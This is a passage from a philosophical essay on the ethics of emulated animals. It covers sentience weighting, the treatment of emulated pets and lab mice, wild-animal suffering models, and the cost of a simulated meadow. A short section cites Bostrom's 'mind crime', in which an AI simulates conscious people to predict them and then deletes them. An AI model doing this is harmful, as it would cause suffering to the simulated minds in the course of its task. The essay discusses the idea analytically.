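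Averaging doesn't settle this either, because the result can depend on whether the unit is a human or a mouse. Suppose someone thinks that a is equally likely to be 0 or 2. With the human as the unit, money spent on mice buys 1,230 times as much weight as the same money spent on humans if a is 0, and 1/1,230 as much if a is 2. The average is about 615, which strongly favors mice. With the mouse as the unit, money spent on humans buys 1/1,230 as much weight as the same money spent on mice if a is 0, and 1,230 times as much if a is 2. The average is again about 615, but it now strongly favors humans, even though the beliefs about a are the same.

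People know human pain at first hand, which is some reason to use it as the unit. But when the exponent is this uncertain, using human pain as the unit favours small animals, so a large total for emulated flies may partly reflect the choice of unit. The problem mostly affects comparisons between species. It is no reason to ignore an emulated mouse's pain when the alternative is the same mouse without the pain, because any positive weight is enough to prefer the mouse without pain.

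Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for a similar conflict between humans and digital minds. For someone who only wants the greatest total welfare, giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans would be 99.99% as good as the best outcome. They think this split might also be at least 90% as good for humans as getting everything, because the economy would be so much larger. Similar reasoning applies to someone who doubts that emulated flies matter but isn't sure. Setting aside a small share of a project's budget to keep its flies out of pain would cost little if the flies feel nothing, and could prevent a great deal of suffering if they can feel pain.

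## How emulated pets and laboratory animals should be treated

People can decide how to treat a single mouse without first settling those totals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg proposed a rule for such decisions that he called a principle of analogy. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the rule is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the animal it copies, and to treat it the same way. Under this rule, a laboratory that must anaesthetise a living mouse before cutting it open should do the same for an emulated one.

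### Sandberg's reasons

In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg imagines reaching into a cage and pinching a rat's tail. The rat squeals and runs away, and the pinch is a serious matter under the rules on animal research. He then imagines putting on virtual reality gloves and pinching the tail of an emulated rat in a simulated cage, and asks whether this is as bad. In a paper quoted by Live Science, he writes that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse" is present when someone pinches an emulated mouse's tail.

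The person doing the pinching would have the impulse even if the emulation felt nothing. Sandberg's main argument for the rule is about what the mouse might feel. He doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it. All known suffering happens in flesh and blood, but this is weak evidence that software can't suffer, because nobody has had a chance to observe anything else. He concludes that it is better to be safe than sorry. Protecting a mouse that feels nothing wastes some effort and perhaps loses an experiment, but a laboratory that wrongly ignores a mouse's pain may cause that pain in thousands of copies.

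He doesn't extend this caution to every program. One evening he switched off his office computer, realised he was also deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

The words "could have" in Sandberg's rule leave some room for interpretation. Someone who gives an emulated mouse a 24.5% chance of being sentient might count its pain at about a quarter of a living mouse's, whereas the rule seems to count it in full. Both approaches recommend a precaution that takes almost no money or effort. But they can disagree if a laboratory has to choose between burning one living mouse and burning several emulated ones. Burning two emulated mice is worse if their pain counts in full, but at 24.5% it takes five.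 The rule is therefore more convincing as a standard of care than as a way to compare harms.

### Virtual painkillers and a decent life

Sandberg proposed giving emulated animals virtual painkillers rather than stopping research on them. He thought these could work far better than real painkillers because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. A living mouse on painkillers may still feel some pain, and the drug can upset its gut or make it drowsy. Switching off the modelled pain nerves would have no such side effects. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, and an emulated mouse might do the same, but its body can be restored in a moment.

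The main difficulty is choosing which signals to leave out. Silencing the nerves in a paw works like a local anaesthetic, and scientists understand those nerves fairly well. But it doesn't relieve fear, hunger or loneliness, which arise in parts of the brain that are harder to switch off without changing the animal's behaviour. A laboratory studying how mice respond to stress could not remove the stress and still do its experiment.

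Sandberg also wanted emulated animals to have a good quality of life. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested that existing virtual worlds might be too boring for them and need improving. Research on living mice gives some idea of the detail this could require. Handlers traditionally picked mice up by the tail, but The Biologist's *‘Ethical, impactful and better science’* reports that this makes them stressed and anxious, apart from any pinching. A programmer can move an emulated mouse by changing its coordinates, but suddenly being somewhere else might frighten the mouse more than being picked up, so the programmer would have to test this.

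### The rule applied to a fly in a video game

Critics can object that the rule protects crude models too much. If every model built from an animal's wiring gets the animal's protection, then the simulated fly that plays Doom has a claim against its programmer, who stimulates two of its dopamine neurons whenever its character gets hurt.

Sandberg's wording, as quoted by Ars Technica, reduces the problem. He says an emulation should be treated like the animal "absent countervailing evidence", and his simplest example of such evidence is electrical activity unlike the living animal's. There is plenty of countervailing evidence about the Doom fly, which, unlike a living fly, has shown no sign of learning. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) adds that in all of these projects the developer invents how the virtual senses feed into the network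 and how the network's activity becomes movement.

Qubit also describes Stonkfly, a later project by the same programmer, which gave the fly model $100 to trade bitcoin. When the model makes a profit, the program stimulates fifteen reward neurons, and when it makes a loss, the program stimulates two neurons that respond to unpleasant things. Stimulating those two neurons is weak evidence that the model suffers, because in a living fly they matter through what the rest of the brain does with their signals, and the model reproduces little of that.

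Even if the rule applied to the Doom fly, it would require little in practice. The corresponding animal is a fruit fly, and Ars Technica notes that even strict laboratories place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates. This is a weakness of the rule, because if living flies have roughly a one in three chance of feeling pain, people may treat them too carelessly, and the rule would allow the same careless treatment of emulated flies.

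The phrase "absent countervailing evidence" also has the awkward effect of protecting untested models more than those found to be faulty, because a company that never compares its model with a living animal has less evidence against sentience. That may be a useful incentive, since a company that wants to be free of the rule has to do the tests. But a faulty model may still have feelings. Sandberg said that activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that an emulation was not conscious, though he found this case more worrying. A mouse that has seizures may well feel something between them, so abnormal activity should not automatically cancel an emulation's protection.

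### Pausing

Pausing an emulated dog is most like giving a living dog a general anaesthetic. Few people think the period of unconsciousness itself harms the dog. A family that goes away for two weeks may leave a living dog in kennels, where it pines, but if they pause an emulated dog, it goes straight from their last evening at home to their first morning back. The emulated dog also has as much life left when it resumes as when it was paused.

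The best argument against long pauses is that the dog would lose the people it knew. After ten years, the children it played with are adults, and the owner who walked it may be dead. A dog can't understand this. It would just find them gone, much as a living dog does when its owner gives it away.

A pause may also never end. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the company storing the dog fails, or that no working computer can still run the file. The chance that the dog can be restarted after n years is

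0.95^n

which is 60% after ten years, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. A ten-year pause therefore costs the dog 40% of the life it could otherwise have expected, even if the owner fully intends to restart it.

BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to run from time to time. An owner who pauses an emulated dog with no plan to restart it harms it in much the same way as a vet who never brings a dog round from anaesthetic. The harm is serious even though the paused dog wants nothing while it is stopped, and the anaesthetised dog doesn't want to wake up.

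### Deleting

A programmer can delete a running emulation of a dog instantly and without frightening it. If deletion is bad for the dog, it must be because of what the dog loses. According to the deprivation account of death, which Thomas Nagel defended in 1970, death is bad for someone because it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. The account also implies that deletion is good for an emulated dog with only pain ahead of it, as euthanasia is for a biological dog in the same condition.

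If someone deletes one copy of an emulated dog, how much the dog loses depends on what counts as the same dog. Suppose a company starts two dogs from one snapshot, sends them to different families for a year and then deletes one. If each copy is a separate dog, the deleted one has lost the rest of its life. But if a dog survives in whatever continues its memories and habits, it has lost a year of memories and lives on with the other family. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths", such as losing everything since the last backup, which do not seem as bad as ordinary deaths.

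The harm of deleting a copy of an emulated dog is better treated as a matter of degree than as all or nothing. Deletion harms a copy little while another instance closely continues its life, and more as the two grow apart. It seems excessive to say that a company kills a dog whenever it deletes a copy that has run for one second. But after a year apart, the surviving dog has never met the deleted dog's family and can't take over its attachments. Deleting the last copy and every snapshot comes closest to killing a living dog, because nothing is left to continue its life.

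The company might answer that it will use the freed hardware to start another dog with an equally good life. This is known as the replaceability argument, which Peter Singer has discussed for living animals that have no sense of their own future. If the new animal is as happy as the old one would have been, total happiness is the same. One objection is that the new dog's happiness does not benefit the deleted one. Jeff McMahan's work on killing offers a middle position, that losing a future matters less to a being whose present mind has weaker links to that future. A mouse that hardly anticipates tomorrow would then lose less than a dog that waits by the door every evening, and replacing the mouse would be easier to defend.

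Laboratories already make judgements of this kind. During the pandemic, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had to kill all but its "most irreplaceable" mice, according to a researcher there writing in InSight+. Others began planning how to preserve their mouse lines. In this sense, a mouse is irreplaceable if researchers would struggle to breed another like it, regardless of what the mouse itself would lose by dying. Laboratories can preserve a line by storing embryos, but preserving a particular mouse would require a snapshot.

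Early emulations will probably have faults, and some may be in constant distress. For emulated humans, Sandberg foresaw a growing number of "patients" that nobody could cure or was allowed to switch off, because killing a biological human in the same condition would be forbidden. His rule is easier to follow for mice, since laboratories routinely kill living mice that are suffering badly. Unlike the owner of a living mouse, the owner of an emulated one can also stop it, ending its distress at once, and keep the file in case somebody learns how to repair it.

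### Resetting and erasing memories

An owner who resets an emulated dog to yesterday's state every morning for a year gives it 365 days of life, but the dog takes each one to be the same day. If only feelings matter and it was a good day, this is as good as an ordinary year and perhaps better, because the dog never gets bored or old. Someone who thinks friendship is part of a good life will disagree. The dog can't learn a new game or grow fonder of anyone. The most similar living dog is one with severe dementia, a condition owners don't usually wish for, even if the dog seems content.

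A single reset after a bad event is easier to defend. Suppose another dog attacks an emulated dog, and the owner immediately restores it to its state five minutes before the attack. The emulated dog loses a few minutes of memory and avoids what might be years of fear. Vets already give anxious dogs drugs and gradually train them to tolerate whatever frightens them, and a quick reset would achieve more with less distress. But if the owner discovers the problem a month later, a reset would also erase everything good that happened since the attack. Removing only the memory of the attack would require knowing which connections store it and what else they store.

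Resetting an emulated dog removes the effects of past pain but doesn't undo the pain itself, so a cruel owner could use resets to hide abuse. A living dog beaten every evening will flinch when a hand comes near, and a vet or neighbour may notice. If an owner beat an emulated dog every evening and restored it every morning, it would greet every visitor happily. This is a good reason to require that every reset be recorded in a log the owner can't alter.

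### Restoring a dead pet

When a living dog dies, its owner can pay a company to clone it, but the clone shares only its genes and must learn everything again. A dog restored from a snapshot would know its name and its family. It has a strong claim to be the same dog if a dog is whatever continues its memories and habits, but it is a new dog with the old dog's memories if every instance is a separate dog. Either way, it will need the people it remembers, so someone who restores it to see whether the file still works, and then loses interest, has treated it badly.

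It is less clear whether anyone has a duty to restore a dead pet. If death harms a dog only by taking away its future, refusing to give that future back looks like part of the same harm. But an owner with thousands of snapshots of one mouse, any of which could start a life, surely doesn't owe it thousands of lives. The claim to more life seems to belong to the mouse whose life stopped. The owner could meet that claim by restarting the latest healthy snapshot, since the others are records of the same mouse's past.

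### Editing a dog to enjoy neglect

Suppose an owner works long hours and pays a programmer to edit her emulated dog so that it enjoys being alone. The dog used to whine at the door, and now it lies in an empty garden and feels delighted. If the quality of a life depends only on how it feels, the edit has improved the dog's life.

Breeders have been changing dogs to suit human purposes for thousands of years. Nautilus describes a project led by the geneticist Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop laboratory mice that feel far less pain and suffering than current ones. Anyone who supports that project has some reason to support editing the dog, since both changes make an animal suffer less from what people were going to do to it anyway.

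The two cases differ in three ways. Esvelt's mice would be born that way, while the edit takes away the dog's existing attachment to its family. Removing the pain of loneliness is also a smaller change than making loneliness delightful. A dog that merely stopped minding being alone would still enjoy company, but one that preferred to be alone might avoid it. Finally, the owner could have found the dog another home, whereas researchers who need to study a painful disease may have no other way to do so.

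Editing also weakens the evidence about how the dog feels. Sandberg's rule works because people know a lot about what is good and bad for living dogs. No living dog is delighted by neglect, so the owner has no living counterpart to compare the edited dog with. If it wags its tail in the empty garden, the programmer may have changed its feelings or only its behavior, and the owner can't easily tell which.

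### Owners who lose interest

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows digital pets over many years. A company called Blue Gamma sells "digients", software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from their caretakers. Digients grow from artificial genomes and copy no particular animal, so they are not emulations, but their owners have the same controls over them as owners of emulated pets would have. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains them for the company.

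Customers love the digients at first, then find them demanding. Many owners suspend theirs and never start them again, and Blue Gamma closes. Ana and a small group of other owners keep theirs running. Years later, users of the digients' virtual world move to a newer one that can't run digients, leaving the remaining digients in an almost empty world. Their owners can't afford to have the software rewritten. A company that sells virtual sexual partners offers to pay for the work if it can copy the digients and change what they find rewarding, so that they will love its customers.

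Nothing in the story suggests that the suspended digients suffer. The digients whose owners stayed loyal have a hard time, because they are awake to notice how few companions they have left. So a pause may be better than neglect, although it can become a quiet way of abandoning a pet. The story also shows that good owners are not enough. Ana is devoted to her digient, but its life still depends on whether a company she doesn't control keeps an old platform running. By the time the offer arrives, editing looks like a way to rescue the digients, which is a much harder case than an owner editing her dog because she doesn't want to walk it.

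Chomanski gives a more general account of this kind of dependence. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so B is less vulnerable if more people can supply what it needs, if the need is less important, or if A has less freedom to refuse. An emulated dog is very vulnerable on all three counts. A neglected living dog might slip out and find food, or a neighbour might take it in, but an emulated dog needs hardware for every moment of its life and usually has only one supplier.

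*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) compares this relationship to the one between a god and its creatures. Someone who runs a simulated world can cause disasters in it, raise the dead and change the past by returning to a save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza concluded that such a person also has the obligations of a god.

Chomanski doubts that obligations alone will protect emulated animals. He imagines a city where every stray kitten and puppy will die before it can feel anything unless people accept a genie's offer to place it with a family. Accepting would clearly be right if everyone always acted justly, and clearly wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. Real people are mostly self-interested and often ignorant, so he thinks whether it is right to accept the offer, or to make emulated cats and dogs, depends on whether institutions give people selfish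 reasons to treat the animals well.

Chomanski is also suspicious of the institutions people usually propose, because self-interested people would run those too. Whoever profits from licensing could come to control it, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people they are supposed to protect. For emulated humans, he prefers competing protection agencies, which would want to keep their customers. Animals can't hire an agency, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. This would give people a financial reason to look for abused emulations. They would also profit if there were more abuse to find, but he hopes that companies selling liability insurance to the makers of emulations would work to prevent abuse.

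This might work for large companies, but a private owner's emulated dog may run on a computer that no outsider ever sees, and if the dog were reset daily, its behaviour would give a lawyer no evidence. Chomanski's graded definition also suggests a simpler measure, which is to require that emulated pets be stored in a file format that several companies can run. A dog's life would then not end because one company closed, and an owner who lost interest could give the dog to someone else. In Chiang's story, a shared format would have kept the digients from being left in an empty world.

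### Cruelty when nothing is felt

These arguments all assume that the animal might feel something, but Kant's view of animals offers a reason to treat emulations well even if they feel nothing. He thought that someone who is cruel to animals becomes harder towards people too. Sandberg, quoted in Inverse, says that on such theories our duties to animals are "merely indirect duties towards humanity". On this view, pinching the emulated rat may damage the character of the person who does it, whether or not the rat feels the pinch.

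Some reactions to the fly games fit this view. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) wrote that the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient and that he wouldn't want the experiments to stop, but that he still had a "nagging feeling of wrongness". An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan said that no conscious fly was trapped in the computer, but called it revealing that people with a digital copy of a small nervous system sent it into battle rather than letting it fly around a virtual garden. Qubit reports that one person felt so sorry for the flies that they built them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

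Experiments with robot animals confirm that such feelings are common. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. Viewers were more physically aroused and reported more negative feelings when someone mistreated the robot than when someone treated it kindly. In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people played a game with iCat, a talking robot with a cat's face, and then had to switch it off. They hesitated almost three times as long when it had been clever and agreeable as when it had been neither.

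Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a small robot bug with a mallet. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer, and the link was stronger when the researchers had given the robot a backstory. How someone treats a robot animal may therefore reveal something about their character, but the researchers did not test whether mistreating one makes a person crueller. The people who hit the bug without hesitation may already have been less empathetic, or may have seen more clearly that it was a toy.

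The closest evidence on lasting effects comes from violent video games, and it is mixed. Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) combined 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants and found that playing such games predicted slightly more physical aggression later. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) found no link in about 1,000 British teenagers. An emulated dog that knows its owner and cries when hurt might affect people more than a game character does, because the owner would have to ignore the crying day after day. Nobody has studied this, so the corrupting effect is plausible but unproven.

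The argument about people's character also covers scripted animals, because an owner who torments a robot dog may practise the same cruelty as one who torments an emulation. But it doesn't protect animals that nobody sees. A laboratory could run a painful experiment on ten thousand emulated mice overnight, with nobody watching and a program reporting only the averages in the morning. This would harm hardly anyone's character, and the only strong objection would be that the mice might suffer.

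## Whether emulated wildlife would suffer as wild animals do

Someone could fill a simulated wood with emulated mice, birds and insects, most of which would never meet a visitor. Sandberg's rule gives little guidance on how to treat them, because people mostly leave wild animals alone and disagree about whether life in the wild is good for them. If it is usually bad, a faithful copy of a wood would reproduce the suffering, and u, the value of an average hour in the formula for expected moral size, would be negative.

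### Why wild lives might be bad on balance

Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) calls a life net-negative if the individual would rather not have lived it, because its bad experiences outweighed its good ones. The argument that most wild lives are net-negative starts with birth rates. A starling lays four to six eggs at a time, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000 and a scallop about 2 million. If a population stays roughly the same size, only one offspring per parent survives to breed. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten, and most of them die young.

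Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, argues that suffering outweighs happiness in nature because food and space are limited and natural selection favours whatever spreads the most genes. He thinks people overlook this because they picture adult mammals and birds, a tiny and unusually lucky minority. He concedes that many young animals die before they can feel anything, and that others die quickly or feel little, but he argues that mild suffering in enormous numbers of animals still adds up. He adds that, on some ethical views, nature would be bad even if it contained more happiness than suffering, because one animal's pleasure can't make up for another's misery.

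*The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Tomasik, 2015) puts more weight on dying. Small birds and mammals that reach adulthood live for one to three years at most, and many insects for weeks, so they have few good days to outweigh a painful death. Natural selection probably limits how miserable an animal can be while it still has to function, but that limit disappears once death is certain, because the animal will have no more offspring however bad it feels.

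How strongly early deaths suggest that suffering predominates in the wild depends partly on whether we count lives or hours. Suppose that nine mice out of ten die at ten days old and the tenth lives for a year. Most of these mice have short, bad lives, but the survivor lives 365 of the group's 455 days. If each mouse takes an hour to die, the group spends ten hours dying and nearly 11,000 hours doing everything else. For suffering to outweigh enjoyment, an hour of dying would have to be about 1,100 times as bad as an ordinary hour is good. Being eaten alive might be that bad, and the ordinary hours may not be good at all if the mice spend them cold and hungry.

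A female fruit fly lays about 100 eggs. If two of the offspring live for 30 days and the other 98 die after two, the ones that die young account for 196 of the 256 days lived. But they spend those days as eggs, which presumably feel nothing, or as larvae, for which the evidence of sentience is weaker than for adults. According to Luke Hecht's research, which Wild Animal Initiative summarises, animals face different challenges at different ages, so their welfare can also differ with age. Watching healthy adults is therefore weak evidence of a species' average welfare.

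### Ng's model and its correction

The economist Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, tried to answer the question with evolutionary theory. Ng assumed that pleasure rewards animals for doing what spreads their genes and that suffering penalises them for failing to. Ng also assumed that both use the body's energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last.

In the model, n animals die without breeding for every one that breeds. The one that breeds gets enjoyment E at a cost of C_E, and each of the others suffers S at a cost of C_S. Natural selection favours the widest gap between success and failure that a fixed budget M can cover:

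maximise E(C_E) + S(C_S), where C_E + n × C_S = M

The best division of the budget satisfies

n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that a little more spending would buy. Suffering is expensive in this model because n animals bear its cost and only one bears the cost of enjoyment. So each failure hurts less than a success pleases, and the difference grows with n. Ng saw this as a kind of fairness between species. He nevertheless concluded from a diagram that the n failures together suffer more than the one success enjoys, and called this the Buddhist Premise.

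Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that feeling grows as cost to the power k. With nine failures for every success, the model gives:

| k | Enjoyment of one success, if one failure's suffering is 1 | Suffering of nine failures | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.1 | 9 | Suffering is 4.3 times as great |
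| 1/2 | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 3/4 | 729 | 9 | Enjoyment is 81 times as great |

In all three rows, each additional unit of resources produces less feeling than the last, as Ng assumed, yet either suffering or enjoyment can be greater. Groff and Ng showed that suffering must be greater if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, but they knew of no clear evidence about whether it does.

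They also tried a logarithmic function, partly because human perception seems to work that way. People can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one, but not a 100-centimetre line from a 101-centimetre one. If failures vastly outnumber successes, the average animal's suffering then exceeds its enjoyment by

ln((αM + 1) / 2)

where M is now the budget per animal and α measures how cheaply its body produces feeling. Suffering is greater if αM is above 1, and enjoyment is greater if it is below 1. If animals with larger brains have larger budgets, suffering might predominate in mice while enjoyment predominates in flies. But Groff and Ng warn that α may be smaller in larger animals, which could cancel the effect.

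Groff and Ng concluded that evolutionary theory does not settle whether suffering outweighs enjoyment among wild animals, and that the many writers who had relied on the 1995 result should become less pessimistic. In a talk on the paper, Groff argued that enjoyment may predominate in some species.

In *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) argues that the correction could mislead people in the other direction. He accepts that an adult mayfly, which lives for a day or two, may have little use for pain. A baby sea turtle will probably be eaten, but if it survives, it will need its flippers for another 50 years or more. Only survivors breed, so selection preserves the capacity for pain that protected them, and the hatchlings that die have it too.

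Gloor adds that hunger has to last until an animal eats, no matter how often it gets hungry. Internal parasites can cause pain for a long time even when the host can do nothing about them. An animal in chronic pain may still breed, while one in constant bliss would probably stop looking for food. These points are good reasons not to expect evolution to have softened the worst parts of wild animals' lives, though they don't show that the average wild life is bad.

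### What an emulation would inherit

An emulated mouse would inherit feelings as strong as those evolution gave the original, but its maker would decide how often anything triggered them, which could make its life much better than a wild mouse's. In the middle row of the table, one wild animal in ten succeeds, and one success is as good as nine failures are bad, so the feelings of ten animals add up to zero. If five of the ten succeeded in a simulated wood, the total would be 5 × 9 − 5 × 1 = 40. Success would come to feel less good only if the maker let the animals evolve for many generations.

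In a faithful copy of an ecosystem, an emulated mouse would go short of food in winter, carry parasites and run from owls. An inaccurate copy could be even worse. Gloor cites Michael St Jules's argument that animals are adapted to particular conditions, so most changes to those conditions probably make their lives worse. A simulated wood with slightly wrong smells might keep the mouse constantly anxious.

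Horta's argument relies mainly on the deaths of young animals, which are harder to copy than hunger. For an emulated mouse to have pups, modellers would have to simulate how a brain grows from an embryo. Starting another adult from a snapshot would be much easier. The cheapest emulated wildlife to produce might therefore have no infants, and its welfare would depend on how the adults lived and died.

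Makers could also remove many of the hardships adults face. Virtual food costs almost nothing, and makers can leave out parasites. An emulated fox could hunt scripted mice, and emulated mice could run from a scripted fox that never catches them. This would prevent the killing but not the fear. Tomasik describes experiments in which mice exposed to a cat for five minutes showed lasting changes, including trouble learning a maze more than two weeks later. So the scripted fox should probably stay away most of the time.

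If few animals die, few can be born, or the wood fills up. Ng gave an example in which a life that lasts long enough to breed is worth +2 and a shorter life is worth −1. If each parent has ten young and three survive, the total is −1. If each has five and two survive, it is +1. In a stable population only one survives per parent, so on Ng's values the total is −7 with ten young, zero with three and +1 with two. He also found that, in a standard model of competing species, birth rates don't affect the number of animals once populations settle. A designer could therefore cut births without ending up with fewer animals.

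The maker's freedom to choose these settings also changes who is responsible for the result. Some people defend natural evolution, despite its cruelty, by arguing that the realistic alternatives were a lifeless world or one without sentient animals. The maker of a simulated wood has many more alternatives. Someone who believes people should leave wild animals alone can still object to creating new ones and making them starve.

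### How much suffering each purpose requires

In an essay on spreading life into space, Tomasik (2014) lists reasons people might create virtual wildlife. They might want to see what Earth used to look like, or to have animals in a game. Biologists might want to study the animals, and some environmentalists might value simulated nature for its own sake.

Emulated animals need to suffer least when they serve only as scenery. A visitor who sees a hawk circling far overhead cannot tell whether it has a brain, so a scripted hawk will do. If she wants to watch an emulated mouse up close, the emulation can run while she is there and pause when she leaves. When she returns after a hard winter, she may expect different flowers and fewer mice, but a simple program can calculate those changes without any mouse living through the winter. A simple program can also replace animals that nobody would notice,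 such as the insects in Tomasik's example of a virtual living room, which fly into a hot lamp or get caught in a spider's web.

Hunting games are a little harder to judge. A scripted deer can flee and fall convincingly enough for most players. If a company used an emulated deer because it behaved less predictably, fear would be part of what made the deer run. But the pain of the wound would add nothing to the game, so the company could stop the emulation when the arrow hit and replace the deer with a scripted one.

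Ecological research may require emulated animals to run continuously, even when nobody is observing them. The number of voles alive in spring depends on what each one ate and fled from all winter, so pausing some of them overnight would change the result. But most questions about populations can be answered without emulated brains. Ecologists already use equations that track only population sizes, and simple programs in which each animal follows a few rules. Emulation would help most when the answer depends on how animals feel and decide. For instance, elk become more watchful when wolves arrive, and a study of how that affects the herd would need to emulate their fear accurately. Even then, researchers could emulate a few dozen elk, work out the rules they follow, and use those rules to script thousands more.

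A stored snapshot, which has no experiences, could preserve a species about to die out. Showing people how the animal moved and called would require running a few emulated animals, and these could be well fed. Preservation would require the most suffering if people wanted to preserve wild nature itself, with its hunting and starvation. Tomasik suggests that such people might especially value a simulation without human observers. It would have to run continuously, and leaving out anything painful would defeat its purpose.

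### A simulated hectare

Suppose that a company builds one hectare of meadow for visitors, with 100,000 insects, 50 mice and 10 small birds. These numbers are assumptions, not counts from a real meadow. If the average insect costs as much to run as a fruit fly and the birds cost as much as zebra finches, the estimated prices per species give:

| Group | Number | Share of all animals | Cost per hour today | Share of cost |
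|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 100,000 | 99.94% | $1,000–$4,000 | 25% |
| Mice | 50 | 0.05% | $2,200–$9,000 | 55% |
| Birds | 10 | 0.01% | $800–$3,100 | 20% |

Insects make up nearly all the animals, though mice account for most of the computation. The insects also have about three-quarters of the neurons, so even someone who weights animals by neuron count should worry most about the insects, setting aside doubt about whether they feel anything. Replacing them with scripted insects would cut the computation by only a quarter but would remove almost every animal that might suffer. The table leaves out bodies, so the saving would be larger if simulating 100,000 insect bodies took a lot of computation.

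At the lower prices, the meadow costs $4,000 an hour, or about $35 million a year if it runs continuously. If visitors come for two hours a day and the animals are paused the rest of the time, the cost falls to $2.9 million a year. The animals also live a twelfth as many hours, which limits any suffering.

A real hectare probably has far more insects. Tomasik cites a 1964 estimate of 10^18 insects alive at one time. Spread evenly over the world's 15 billion hectares of land, that is about 67 million per hectare. Emulating that many would cost at least $670,000 an hour, and the cost of the mice and birds would be trivial by comparison. Insects would account for more than half the total cost once there were more than about 300,000 of them.

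Suppose the company runs a million copies of its meadow. It would have 100 billion emulated insects, one ten-millionth of the estimated wild population, and would pay about $4 billion an hour. Matching the whole wild population would cost $10 quadrillion an hour, around 80 times what the world economy produces in a year. If computing costs halved every two to four years, this hourly cost would take 46 to 92 years to fall to about $1.2 billion. Emulated insects are therefore likely to be a tiny addition to the number of living ones for many decades.

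### Mind crime

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm done to minds inside a computation. The usual example is an AI that predicts how people will behave by simulating them in such detail that the simulated people are conscious. They live through the situation the AI is testing, which may be terrible, and then the AI deletes them. Isolating the computer from the outside world doesn't prevent this, because the harm happens inside it.

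An ecologist who tests a rabbit disease on emulated rabbits could do the same kind of harm without any AI or cruelty. Isolating the test protects living rabbits but not the emulated ones. More detail may make the forecast more accurate, but it may also make the emulated rabbits more likely to feel the disease.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, worries that a very advanced AI might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to learn what kinds of aliens could exist. Most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth, as he thinks most wild animals do. He points out that a living planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run far more minds. It could also turn almost any planet into computers, including planets that could never support life. He estimates a chance of about 70% that colonising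 space would increase total suffering, leaving aside any happiness it would also create.

That estimate covers many kinds of suffering besides that of simulated wildlife, and there is good reason to expect less suffering among the wildlife. A program that simulates billions of planets has to save computation somewhere, and the feelings of individual animals are an obvious thing to leave out. Evolution depends on which animals survive and breed, and rough statistics might predict that well enough. But if small details of behaviour changed the course of evolution, an accurate simulation might have to include the animals' brains.

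### Whether happy wildlife would still be wildlife

If makers can remove most of the suffering, emulated wildlife could do a lot of good. Shulman and Bostrom argue that minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently could make the world more valuable from an impartial point of view. An emulated meadow of well-fed mice would be a modest example. If creating happy animals is good, someone who could afford a million such meadows would have a reason to build them.

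Horta describes views on which happiness can never make up for suffering. On those views, the emulated meadows are at best harmless. Discussing the spread of natural ecosystems, Gloor argues that even people who think nature contains more happiness than suffering could find better ways to create happiness. This also applies to the emulated meadows, if purpose-built minds would be happier on the same hardware. The case for emulated wildlife is therefore strongest for people who value the existence of mice in itself, as well as happiness.

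Some people will object that animals protected from hunger and danger are no longer wildlife. In *Naturalizing and systematizing evil*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston holds that struggle and stress are as essential to natural systems as the support those systems give to life, and that new forms of life always arise through conflict. A mouse's sharp hearing, speed and caution evolved because predators caught the mice that lacked them. In a meadow without predators, those traits would be useless and might disappear over many generations of simulated evolution.

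The objection is much stronger against changing the mouse than against changing its surroundings. An emulated mouse edited to feel no fear has lost part of what made it a copy of a mouse, but one with plenty to eat and no fleas is still an ordinary mouse, just as a deer in a park without wolves is still a deer. It can forage, dig, climb and raise its head at a strange noise, and its maker can hide the food if it needs some challenge to live well.

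Rolston may also be right that a wild meadow has something valuable that a safe one lacks. But in a simulated meadow, owls hunt only because someone put them there, and they catch as many mice as that person allows. Anyone who adds owls to make the meadow wilder has to explain who gains enough from the wildness to justify the deaths, since the mice gain nothing.

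## What emulated animals would change for living animals and the law

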